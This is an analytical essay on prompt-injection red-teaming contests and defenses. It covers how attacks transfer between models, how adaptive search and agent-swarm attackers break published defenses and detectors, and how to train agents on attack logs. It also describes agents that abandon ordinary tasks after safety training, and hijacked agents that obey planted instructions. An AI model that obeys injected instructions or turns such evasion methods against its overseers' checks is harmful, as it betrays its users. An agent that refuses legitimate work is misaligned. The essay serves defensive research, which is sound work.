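Noise is probably less harmful in an agent game too. Some of the Arena's logged successes were flukes, but a fluke doesn't give the developer a wrong label, because the agent should ignore the planted instruction whether the attack works every time or one time in 20. Labeling errors can still occur when a judge makes a mistake or when people disagree about whether the agent should have followed an instruction it found.

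### Estimating how many techniques are left to find

The organizers of a particular contest can use a simple calculation on the log to estimate roughly whether their players have nearly run out of techniques, which they can't learn from the theory.

Suppose a contest has produced 500 successes, each labeled with one technique, and three of the techniques appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will use a new technique is

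3 / 500 = 0.6%.

If any one of the 500 successes in the log had come last, its technique would have been new only if it was one of the three that appear once. New techniques should therefore turn up in about 0.6% of further successes. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed this method while working on German ciphers during the Second World War.

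In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to fuzzers, which search for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of generated inputs. After 12 hours of testing an image library, one fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths through the code that had each been taken by only one input. The estimated chance that the next input would reach a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen below one in a million, which gave the tester a reason to stop.

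An estimate based on three techniques is imprecise. The number could easily have been one or five by chance, which would have made the estimate 0.2% or 1%. A guarantee that holds for any mix of techniques is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a bound that lets the true chance differ from its expected value by as much as √(ln(4/γ)/N), where N is the number of successes and γ is the accepted risk of being wrong. For 500 successes and a 5% risk, that is about nine percentage points.

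The calculation also changes when one attack uses several techniques, as most Arena attacks did. Böhme's version for this case divides by the total number of technique labels. If the 500 successes had four labels each, the estimate would be 3/2,000, or 0.15%, and would refer to the next label instead of the next attack.

The choice of catalogue matters even more. The rarest of the Arena's 27 published techniques appears in 1,152 attempts, so none appears only once and the estimate for the whole log is zero. The organizers' short catalogue merged or dropped anything rare, so the zero doesn't show that players had exhausted every technique. A useful estimate would need the finer clusters behind the catalogue.

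### Why a new crowd or a retrained model changes the estimate

The 0.6% figure holds only if the same attackers keep choosing techniques in the same way against the same model. Even fuzzers don't meet this condition, because they save inputs that reach new code and build on them. Ten minutes into one of Böhme's tests, the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but actual coverage reached 83.3%. Böhme also found tests in which discovery seemed to level off before the fuzzer suddenly found many more paths. Contest players build on each other's discoveries in a similar way, so a week with few new techniques may not mean they are running out of ideas.

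A new crowd brings different habits. If the first contest attracted mainly people who write persuasive emails, programmers might favor techniques that the first group rarely tried, and organizers couldn't use the old log to predict how often those techniques would succeed. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* makes a separate estimate for each source of discoveries. Organizers could do the same for each group of players and recruit more people from the groups that are still finding something new.

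*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) provides some evidence that different attackers find different attacks. Three language models attacked agents in 21 scenarios. Together, they found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best of them found alone, but they had three times the budget, so they found fewer per contest between attacker and agent. The comparison doesn't show how many the best attacker would have found with the larger budget, and distinct inputs aren't necessarily distinct techniques.

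Retraining the model changes the estimate even if players keep writing the same attacks. Suppose five common techniques account for 497 of the 500 successes, and retraining blocks those five completely but nothing else. Against the old model, the next 1,000 successes would have included about six with new techniques and perhaps another six with the three techniques seen once. Only those 12 would still work against the retrained model, so about half of the successes would use new techniques, up from 0.6%.

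Each success would also take about 80 times as many attempts. A developer who only counted successes might decide that the second contest wasted money, although each success in it would be far more likely to reveal something new. Real training would block the common techniques less completely and might also weaken some of the rare ones. But players who kept failing would start looking for other techniques, which would make the old estimate even less useful.

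## Whether robustness carries over to other models and to attackers who adapt

A developer who retrains an agent on attacks logged in a contest may replace the underlying model a few months later, and by then attackers will have had time to study the defense. Either development could undo what the training achieved. Few researchers have measured whether defenses carry over to a new model, so most of the evidence concerns whether attacks do.

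### Attacks on strong models and attacks on weak ones

After the Arena closed, Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 2,679 benchmark attacks on all 13 contest models and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without reasoning. They sorted the results by the model each attack had originally succeeded against.

| Attacks that had beaten | Number in the benchmark | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
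|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun on the same model) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that beat a strong model usually work on weaker ones too, but attacks that beat a weak model rarely work on stronger ones. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL did no better against Opus than contest attempts in general, about 0.5% of which succeeded. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives a range of 15% to 50% for transfer between models in earlier Gray Swan testing. An overall figure like that would hide how much transfer depends on which model the attack beat first.

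Similarly, the winners of LLMail-Inject noticed that emails that got past the language-model judge usually got past the text classifier and TaskTracker without changes. Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model won't treat it as instructions, needed its own attacks. Defenses therefore can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong, and the same may be true of models. Dziemian and colleagues found that the techniques that worked best on open-weight models mostly differed from those that worked best on GPT and Claude models.

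They suggest that the table is lopsided because an attack that beats a well-trained model has to exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and other models share this weakness. Simpler tricks, on this account, beat weak models but fail on strong ones. This is plausible, but the choice of scenarios could produce part of the same pattern. Players broke Opus in at most 17 of the 41 scenarios, counting the four pilot ones. The 276 attacks on Qwen3 VL must come from at least 31 scenarios, because the benchmark kept no more than nine per scenario. In at least 14 of those scenarios, therefore, nobody had beaten Opus. The 44 attacks on Opus come only from scenarios where attackers could beat it. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would separate the two explanations, but the published table pools attacks from all scenarios.

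### Which logs are worth having

A company defending a strong model would learn little from a log of attacks on a weak one. About 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the benchmark, succeeded against Opus, and at least 22 of those were originally developed against it. The other 2,635 attacks therefore accounted for at most about 45 successes. The 95 public attacks would be the least useful to such a company, since none of them worked on a closed model.

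A company defending a weak model needs both kinds, because the attacks on Opus poorly represent the simpler attacks that would also work on its model.

Successful attacks on the strongest model, Opus, are also scarce. Players made about 12,000 attempts and succeeded roughly 60 times, and the benchmark includes 44 of those successes. With so few attacks, the rates in the first row are imprecise. A measured rate of 44% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 60%.

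Some of the 44 successful attacks on Opus were probably flukes too. In the reruns, attacks on Claude and GPT models beat their original targets again at least half the time, so up to 22 of the 44 could have been flukes. A model that almost never fails should produce a higher share of flukes, yet the rerun rate was about the same as for weak models such as Qwen3 VL. But the organizers reran each attack only once, so they couldn't tell an attack that works half the time from one that works nearly always. Players could also adapt a winning attack from one model to another during the contest, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

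Testing whether a *defense* transfers would require training two different models on the same log and attacking both, and none of these results come from such a test. The nearest result comes from TaskTracker, the LLMail-Inject detector that reads a model's internal activity. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained it on the same data with three underlying models. It caught 76% of the first-phase emails that triggered the tool with the oldest model, and 88% and 95% with the two newer ones. The training data remained useful when the model changed, at least for a detector and for models from one family.

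### Twelve defenses and attackers who adapt

The best-known test of adaptive attackers is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked twelve published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed attacks or automated attacks not tailored to the defense.

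Their main method for agents is a search in which one language model writes a candidate injection, the team runs it against the defended agent, and a second model grades from 1 to 10 how close it came to succeeding. The search keeps the best and most varied candidates, shows them to the first model and repeats, for up to 800 queries. For four of the defenses, the team instead trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning and gave it the section of the paper describing how the defense worked.

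The rates below are shares of test cases that the attacker eventually broke, not shares of attempts.

| Defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside data | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety prompt (against jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
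| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
| ProtectAI's detector | Classifies text | 90% |
| Prompt Guard | Classifies text | 94% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text | 71% |
| Model Armor | Classifies text | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the data disrupts a secret test task | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 89% |

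The rates for the four classifiers, the first two prompting defenses and MELON come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The team left out CaMeL and similar defenses because their fixed plans would have made the attack impossible in most of these test cases.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize. They point out that research on image classifiers found meaningful robustness only when developers generated new attacks against the model throughout its training, and only against the kinds of attack they generated. If the same holds for agents, it favors self-play and frequent contest rounds over training once on an old log of attacks.

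However, the three trained defenses had learned from attacks that researchers generated by rule or by optimization, not from a large log of human attacks. Meta SecAlign was trained on templated attacks in tasks that involved no tools. The results are a warning about fixed training sets, such as contest logs, but training on a varied log of human attacks might have worked better.

### What the same experiment shows about cost

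The table seems to show total failure, partly because a test case counts as broken whether the attacker needed five tries or 500. Nasr and colleagues also recorded the median number of queries before the first success, excluding cases that the search never broke. Meta SecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, so the first two rows below are close to a before-and-after comparison.

| Agent | Fixed attack, share of cases broken | Adaptive search, share of cases broken | Median queries to first success | Benign utility |
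|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 | 56.7% |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 | 53.6% |

Meta SecAlign's training cut the fixed attack's success rate by six-sevenths but barely reduced the chance that a persistent attacker would get in. It did make that attacker work about 2.6 times as hard, with no loss of benign utility. GPT-5 Mini with no added defense was harder to break than Meta SecAlign was after its training, but GPT-5 Mini's results on the fixed attack did not suggest that a search would beat it three times out of four.

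Other adaptive attacks have shown a smaller gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compared static and adaptive attacks on several defenses, including PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points. The result of an adaptive test depends heavily on the attacker's skill, so a defense may survive one only because the attacker was weak.

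### A contest with and without the defenses

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks. For each of five defenses, participants attacked the same task with and without the defense, on six models. They watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest one in each challenge won $200.

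Players beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

Even with the paired design, success rates per submission are a poor measure of how much each defense helped, because players chose what to submit and how often. Of the 30 comparisons in the paper's results, the success rate was higher with the defense in 17, lower in 10 and the same in three. With Prompt Guard in place, for example, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The detector is very unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. More likely, players who had solved one version of a task reused their solution on the other, then submitted shorter and shorter versions to gain points.

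MELON is the exception. It lowered the human success rate on five of the six models, including a drop from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the instruction must have come from the data. Players didn't know that any defense was in place, so they had no reason to write an attack that would behave differently on the second run. The automated search broke 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B without information about the defense, and 95% once the team gave it the details of MELON. A contest that hides the defense can therefore make it look stronger than it would be against attackers who know how it works.

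People and the search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%, but this compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. GPT-Red's results indicate that automated attackers have improved greatly since then, so the 2025 ranking probably no longer holds.

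### LLMail-Inject before and after its defenses changed

LLMail-Inject comes closest to testing whether a log of past attacks helps against new ones, because its organizers collected attacks, revised the defenses and then invited people to attack again. Players knew which defenses they faced. After each submission, they learned whether a detector had flagged the email and whether the assistant had made the tool call, but they never saw what the assistant wrote.

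| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 9, 2024 to February 3, 2025 | March 13 to April 17, 2025 |
| Registrations | 621 people, 292 teams | 218 more people, 110 more teams |
| Combinations of setting, model and defense | 40 | 24 |
| Submissions | 370,724 | 90,916 |
| Successful submissions | 3,018 | 306 |
| ASR per submission | 0.81% | 0.34% |
| Submissions per success | 123 | 297 |
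| Distinct emails that triggered the tool call | 15% | 10% |

Attackers needed about 2.4 times as many submissions per success in the second phase as in the first. Some of the changes between phases came directly from the log of first-phase attacks, though the log may not explain the whole increase. The organizers built a blocklist from the first phase's successful attacks. They had a language model paraphrase each sentence in those attacks, then blocked any new sentence about as close in meaning to the original as the paraphrases were. They also had a language model rewrite the judge's instructions based on the attacks that had fooled it.

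Other changes relied less on the log. TaskTracker got newer underlying models but no new training data. The organizers also updated the text classifier, stripped out special formatting tokens, and gave the assistant defensive instructions in every setting. They dropped the two settings in which an attacker's email first had to turn up in a search, and the second phase was shorter and had partly different participants. Nobody ran the old defenses alongside the new ones, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the fall in the success rate. The change in settings may hide some of the improvement. In the first phase, spotlighting's complicated formatting confused one of the two assistant models so badly that almost no attack on it worked in most settings, which lowered the first-phase rate for a reason unrelated to security.

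The comparison is cleaner for the detectors, because Abdelnabi and colleagues reran them on every email that had triggered the tool call in either phase.

| Detector | Caught, first-phase attacks | Caught, second-phase attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, earlier version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker, three underlying models | 76.1% to 94.9% | 89.6% to 99.8% |
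| Language-model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The updated classifier caught about seven percentage points more of the old attacks than its predecessor did, and six points more of the new ones. The improvement therefore carried over almost fully to new attacks, which is a small but encouraging result for retraining. But both versions caught 18 or 19 points fewer of the new attacks than of the old ones. The attackers' progress lowered the detection rate by about three times as much as the update raised it, so the updated classifier did worse on the new attacks than its predecessor had done on the old ones.

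TaskTracker did better on the new attacks without learning from the log. Perhaps attacks in the second phase had to disturb the assistant's task more visibly to get past the blocklist and the new instructions. The judge's rate fell only slightly, but the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.6% to 3.5%. The paper lists one version of the judge. If that is the rewritten version, its score on first-phase attacks is inflated, because attacks from that phase had shaped its instructions.

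Nobody in the second phase beat GPT-4o-mini when it was protected by all the defenses at once. Among first-phase teams that tried every setting, about one in six had done so in the hardest one. But combining defenses also adds false alarms. When the organizers later tested the detectors on 1,000 ordinary Enron emails, 10% were flagged by at least one detector.

One of the second phase's top teams had missed the first phase and had only six days to compete. Its members studied published research on how models separate one speaker's text from another's, and wrote a few templates that they adapted to each setting. The revised defenses had made attacks harder, but a small group of newcomers could still succeed within a week.

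### Newer models and stronger attackers

Results from newer models are more hopeful. Of the replayed Arena attacks, 16% worked against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The older model's figure includes 344 attacks that players had written against it, but even if all of those had worked again, the rate for the rest would be about 37%. None of the human attacks that OpenAI replayed against GPT-5.6 worked. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that under 1% of attacks transferred from the Arena work against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

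These large improvements matter in practice because plenty of real attackers will copy old attacks instead of inventing new ones. But the improvements are weak evidence about new attacks because, judging by the transfer table, most of the benchmark's attacks will fail on any strong model, whatever its developer trained it on. Developers may also have trained on the attacks they received. Reporting the 44 attacks on Opus separately would be more informative. At least 44% of those apparently succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, nearly three times the overall rate for that model.

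Attackers who can revise their attacks do even better. The Decoder reports that in a Gray Swan test with strong attacks, success rates were as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Deep and colleagues also ran their adaptive attacker against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had only their default safety settings. Both leaked all three secrets, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took at most ten rounds, and Claude took longer.

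Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether low scores on Arena attacks mean that developers have solved the problem. They wrote 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal is harmless but irrelevant to the user's request. In one, the user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker plants text telling it to record someone's vital signs in a health tracker. A model might refuse to send passwords to a stranger because the request looks like theft, even if it would obey other instructions from the same email. A harmless goal removes that cue, so the test measures only whether the model ignores instructions from the wrong source.

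Their attacker is a group of AI agents split into teams. Each team starts with a different strategy, and the agents test injections, share notes and can see the best attempts so far. This attacker found successful attacks even on the most robust models in the study, and every model was less resistant to a more capable attacker. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did especially badly despite high scores on tests of ability. The Gemini models ran without the separate defenses that Google adds to its products.

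One could fairly object that obeying a pointless instruction isn't the same as causing harm, and that a model that can distinguish the two is safer for its users than this test suggests. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker could build a harmful act from harmless steps. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but ransomware does all three. This reply is reasonable for agents with broad permissions, but less convincing for an agent that can only book tutoring sessions. The finding that resistance depends on the attacker's ability also means that any fixed score can go out of date. A model that looks secure this year could become less secure without changing, because next year's attackers will have better models.

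### What would count as generalization

If a persistent attacker eventually succeeds against nearly every model, it is more useful to measure how much effort a defense adds to an attack than whether the defense can be beaten. A defense generalizes to adaptive attackers if people or programs that know how it works, and that contributed nothing to its training data, need much more effort to beat the agent with the defense than without it. This should hold on new tasks, and the defense should leave the agent about as useful when it isn't under attack.

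No published experiment on a contest log meets all of these conditions, but three results come close enough to suggest the size of the effect. Meta SecAlign's training raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37. LLMail-Inject's revisions coincided with a rise from 123 to 297 submissions per success. Redwood Research's three rounds doubled the time contractors needed to fool its injury classifier. The experiments measured different things, and only Redwood's trained a model on attacks that people had written, but each measure rose two- to threefold.

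An increase of that size is trivial for software that can send thousands of queries. It matters more when each failed attempt carries a risk, such as when a company watches for suspicious emails and blocks the sender. An attacker who could safely send 20 emails would often succeed against an agent that takes 14 tries and usually fail against one that takes 37.

Attackers also spend most of their effort on their first success. In LLMail-Inject's first phase, teams that beat the text classifier needed an average of 157 submissions in the first setting but only 46 to 55 in the other three, apparently because they reused what they had learned. A few slow teams inflate these averages, but the winners described the same pattern. If attackers share what works, later attackers need almost no effort. Training on a log may help most against this reuse, even if it does little to prevent new attacks,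 because a defense that reliably stops known attacks and their rewordings forces each new attacker to start from scratch.

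## How to train a defense on an attack log

A developer first has to decide which log entries to train on, because a raw log consists mostly of attacks that a few active players repeated. The developer then has to choose what the model should learn from each attack. Direct evidence supports some of these choices, but others are inferred from work on automated attacks, detectors or older language tasks.

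### Preparing the log

The obvious first step is to remove duplicates. The Arena's organizers dropped only exact copies, so near-copies remain. Names, addresses and amounts can hide the fact that two attacks use the same technique, as He and colleagues point out, so a stricter filter would replace them with placeholders before comparing texts. The evidence that training on rewordings adds little protection comes from automated attackers, so applying it to human logs is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

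The developer can then label each attack with its techniques. The language model that He and colleagues used for this also quoted the words behind each label, so a person can check it. Most Arena attempts combined techniques, so one attack may need several labels. The labels show which techniques are scarce. PIPETTE's results are direct evidence that adding attacks that use scarce techniques helps when a machine writes the attacks, but for human logs this is also an inference.

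The case for capping the share of any one person or template also rests on inference, and a cap can discard much of the data. The 50 most active Arena participants account for about 7,600 of the 8,648 successes. A cap of 50 attacks per person would discard at least 5,100 of those successes and could still leave the same participants with about 70% of the remainder. It would also lose variety if one person used many techniques. Capping each template is more precise. For example, the simulation template's 63 successes could be cut to 21, one for each scenario it beat. But either cap might do little good. When Fomin balanced the kinds of attack in a detector's training data, accuracy on unseen sources fell by 0.8 points.

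Failed attempts need more sorting. Some aren't really failures. In some Arena runs, for example, the agent took the harmful action but told the user about it. Players also didn't submit about 204,000 of the 271,588 chats for judging, so a developer would have to check those for harmful actions.

The evidence for keeping genuine attacks that failed comes from question answering, where a random sample of attacks made better training data than successful ones alone. Extending this result to agents is a guess, and whether it holds probably depends on the training method. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If the agent resists an attack and finishes the task every time, no attempt beats the average and the model learns nothing. With this method, the useful failed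 attacks are those that sometimes work against the developer's own agent, which the developer can find by replaying them.

A logged attack has one goal, one kind of content and one position in the text. A developer can change all three, then rerun the attack to check that it still works. The best evidence is for changing the position. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B to resist simple injections they had constructed themselves. The trained model completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo when every training injection came at the end of the data, and 84.5% when almost half were moved to the beginning. The idea that moving attacks into new tasks also helps is an inference.

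Direct evidence also supports adding harmless text that resembles an attack. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks in which a less trusted message conflicts with a more trusted one. For example, the developer's message might contain a secret PIN that the user's message asks for. The training also included harmless lookalikes, such as a password that the developer's message describes as not confidential. A model trained without these averaged 0.831 instead of 0.950 on tests for needless refusals, where 1 is perfect, and scored 0.613 instead of 0.773 on helpfulness. Its robustness was slightly higher, at 0.957 compared with 0.941.

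The lookalikes prevented harm more than they taught a general skill. The model's score rose from 0.79 to 1.00 on harmless requests like those in its training, but went from 0.91 to 0.90 on those adapted from Tensor Trust. Shire and Kim's detectors also learned the researchers' own lookalikes much better than other people's, so a developer should probably collect lookalikes from several sources.

### Three ways to learn from one attack

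Suppose a user asks an agent for a recipe, and the data names the dish, an omelette. Someone has added a question about the origins of yoga to the data. The agent should respond with an omelette recipe, but a hijacked agent responds with a history of yoga. An agent can learn to give the recipe through imitation, preference or reinforcement learning.

StruQ, an early defense of this kind, uses imitation. The model sees the data with the yoga question in it, and training makes the recipe more likely by minimizing

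L = −log p(recipe | input).

This formula never mentions the yoga answer. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that this is a weakness, because a language model can produce so many different responses that making one more likely does little to suppress another. Their method, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer the recipe to the yoga answer. It minimizes

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

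x is the input, including the injection, y_w is the recipe, and y_l is the yoga answer. π_θ is the probability the model in training gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability a frozen copy of the original model gives to it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how much a change in the probabilities affects the loss.

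Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Suppose, for illustration, training raises the recipe's log-probability by 2 and lowers the yoga answer's by 8. The expression inside σ is then 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, and the loss falls to about 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it can fall even if the recipe becomes less likely, as long as the yoga answer's log-probability falls by more.

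Chen and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign with attacks that a program optimized using the model's internals. On two small open models, the most successful of these attacks worked 27% and 45% of the time after StruQ training, and 1% and 8% of the time after SecAlign training. Neither method's training included optimized attacks. However, the goal was always to make the model print the same short phrase, and the models had no tools.

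Preference training also needs good examples of both the correct response and the hijacked one. An attack log already contains hijacked responses, but they usually come from a different model, which could be a problem. In the Meta SecAlign experiments, when Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on responses from GPT-5, attacks on InjecAgent succeeded 28.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% when they used the model's own responses. The developer's own model can generate both responses if it is given a clean copy of the task for the correct one and only the injected request for the hijacked one. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) instead produces both by running short programs, but this works only for text-processing tasks that a program can perform.

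Reinforcement learning doesn't require a response written in advance, because it rewards any response that gives a recipe and ignores the yoga question. He et al. measured how reinforcement learning and imitation affected benign utility on AgentDojo, using the same collections of machine-made attacks for both.

| Model and source of training attacks | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
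|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 61.9% | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 61.9% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 61.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 40.2% | 15.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 40.2% | 16.5% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 40.2% | 29.9% | 35.1% |

In all six comparisons, reinforcement learning preserved more utility and imitation produced the more resistant agent. Some of that resistance may reflect the lost utility. He et al. think imitation reduces utility more because the agent gets no feedback once it departs from the recorded example. An agent that starts to distrust ordinary text, for example, is not corrected.

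### How an agent learns to give up

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to abandon its tasks if the reward depends only on avoiding harm. Suppose the reward is 1 for avoiding harm and 0 for obeying the attacker, and an agent that tries to finish its tasks obeys an injection one time in ten. Its average reward is 0.9, but it would get 1 every time if it stopped immediately.

The remedy is to reward the agent only when it finishes the user's task and ignores the attacker's. He and colleagues multiply the two conditions:

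reward = U × (1 − A),

where U is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and A is 1 if it carried out the attacker's, and both are otherwise 0. Stopping now earns nothing.

As the table shows, agents trained with this reward still lost some benign utility. This may be because the agent gets zero both for obeying the attacker and for ignoring the injection but stopping too soon, although the two mistakes need different corrections. PIPETTE therefore adds a score for each token that compares two probabilities: how likely the token would be if someone had pointed out the injection and told the agent to ignore it, and how likely it would be if they had told the agent to obey. With this score and a check on the agent's reasoning, benign utility ended slightly above its starting level on both models.

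*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* also rewards security and task completion together and trains the agent to reason about whether each action serves the user's task. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded on fewer than 10% of 40 vulnerable tasks.

An agent can also learn to give up even when training doesn't reward it for avoiding harm. When Chen and colleagues applied the original SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B, the model's benign utility on AgentDojo fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. Every injection in training came at the end of the data, so a model could succeed by ignoring the last instruction, which in AgentDojo is often the user's own. In one case, a model trained this way returned an empty response when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment.

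Meta SecAlign modifies SecAlign by moving the injections and using the model's own responses. It scores 84.5%, well above the untrained model, but the gain seems specific to Llama 3.3, which often failed to produce a working tool call before the training. Three other models lost one or two points.

### Results against human attackers

Meta SecAlign was trained only on ordinary questions and instructions inserted into other people's data, with no tools and no human attacks. The training still cut the success rate of fixed attacks on agents from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, so a defense trained on simple data can carry over to new tasks.

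People had much less trouble breaking Meta SecAlign. The Arena's benchmark includes 217 attacks that beat it, with at most nine from each scenario, so players must have broken it in at least 25 of the 33 scenarios that don't require vision. In those 33 scenarios, the benchmark also includes 253 attacks that beat DeepSeek V3.1 and 211 that beat Kimi K2, two other open-weight models. Meta SecAlign therefore didn't stand out despite its training, but the contest didn't include the original Llama 3.3, so we can't tell from it how much the training helped.

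Guo and colleagues compared GPT-5 Mini before and after training. Their training data contained no logged human attacks. For each task, an attacking model wrote a message that conflicted with a more trusted one, tried it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised it. The attacks became harder as GPT-5 Mini improved. Python code checked whether GPT-5 Mini had obeyed the more trusted message, so the training didn't depend on another model's judgment.

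They then hired 127 people to attack both versions and let them revise their attempts. Everyone who broke a given combination of model and task type shared a bounty, usually $510. This gave people a reason to work on hard tasks and keep their methods to themselves.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | ASR per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
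| After training, with a second copy checking each response | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

This is good evidence of robustness to new attackers who adapt. The attack success rate per attempt fell nearly fourfold, somewhat more than the two- to threefold gains in other experiments. But the tasks were of the same types as those in training, so the experiment doesn't test robustness on new types of tasks.

Other tests used fixed attacks. After training, the model resisted 94% of prompts from Tensor Trust, up from 86%, when the secret was in the system message, the most trusted one, and 91%, up from 76%, when it was in the developer message. On OpenAI's internal test of injections against agents, resistance rose from 44% to 100%, but on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2 it rose only from 88% to 91%. The model's answers became slightly worse, beating those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time,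 down from 71%.

Guo and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails to attack the finished model. The attacking model's success rate started low and climbed as it trained, so a determined attacker could still make progress.

### Raw attacks or generated variants

A developer can train a defense on logged attacks themselves or on variants of them written by a language model. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested the second approach on chatbot jailbreaks. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six strategies. A language model summarized each strategy and wrote 1,000 attempts to apply it to other harmful requests. The team then used these variants and ordinary requests to train a classifier that screens incoming messages.

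The classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as requests in a different code. It refused hardly any more ordinary requests than before. A defense based on text patterns did nearly as well on attacks with familiar strategies but much worse on the altered versions. Generating more variants made a large difference to the classifier.

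The last finding seems to conflict with the advice to remove rewordings, but the difference is probably that the variants applied each strategy to many different requests, whereas a contest log often repeats a strategy on the same request. The test also covered only the six strategies the defender had seen, and training on more variants can improve a defense against known strategies without preparing it for a new one. The altered versions were also fixed in advance, so nobody revised them after the classifier blocked them.

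For agents, narrow variants can do harm, as in the experiment that added machine-generated attacks based on two templates. None of these studies trained one agent on a raw human log and another on variants of the same attacks, so the choice between them rests on inference. A sensible compromise would be to take a few attacks for each technique from the log, have a model apply them to many tasks, and keep the variants that still work. This wouldn't help with techniques missing from the log.

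### Who can train on what

Most developers can't follow this recipe with the Arena's data because the public received only 95 attacks. Each participating laboratory gets the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models, according to Dziemian and colleagues. Only the government institutes receive all the data.

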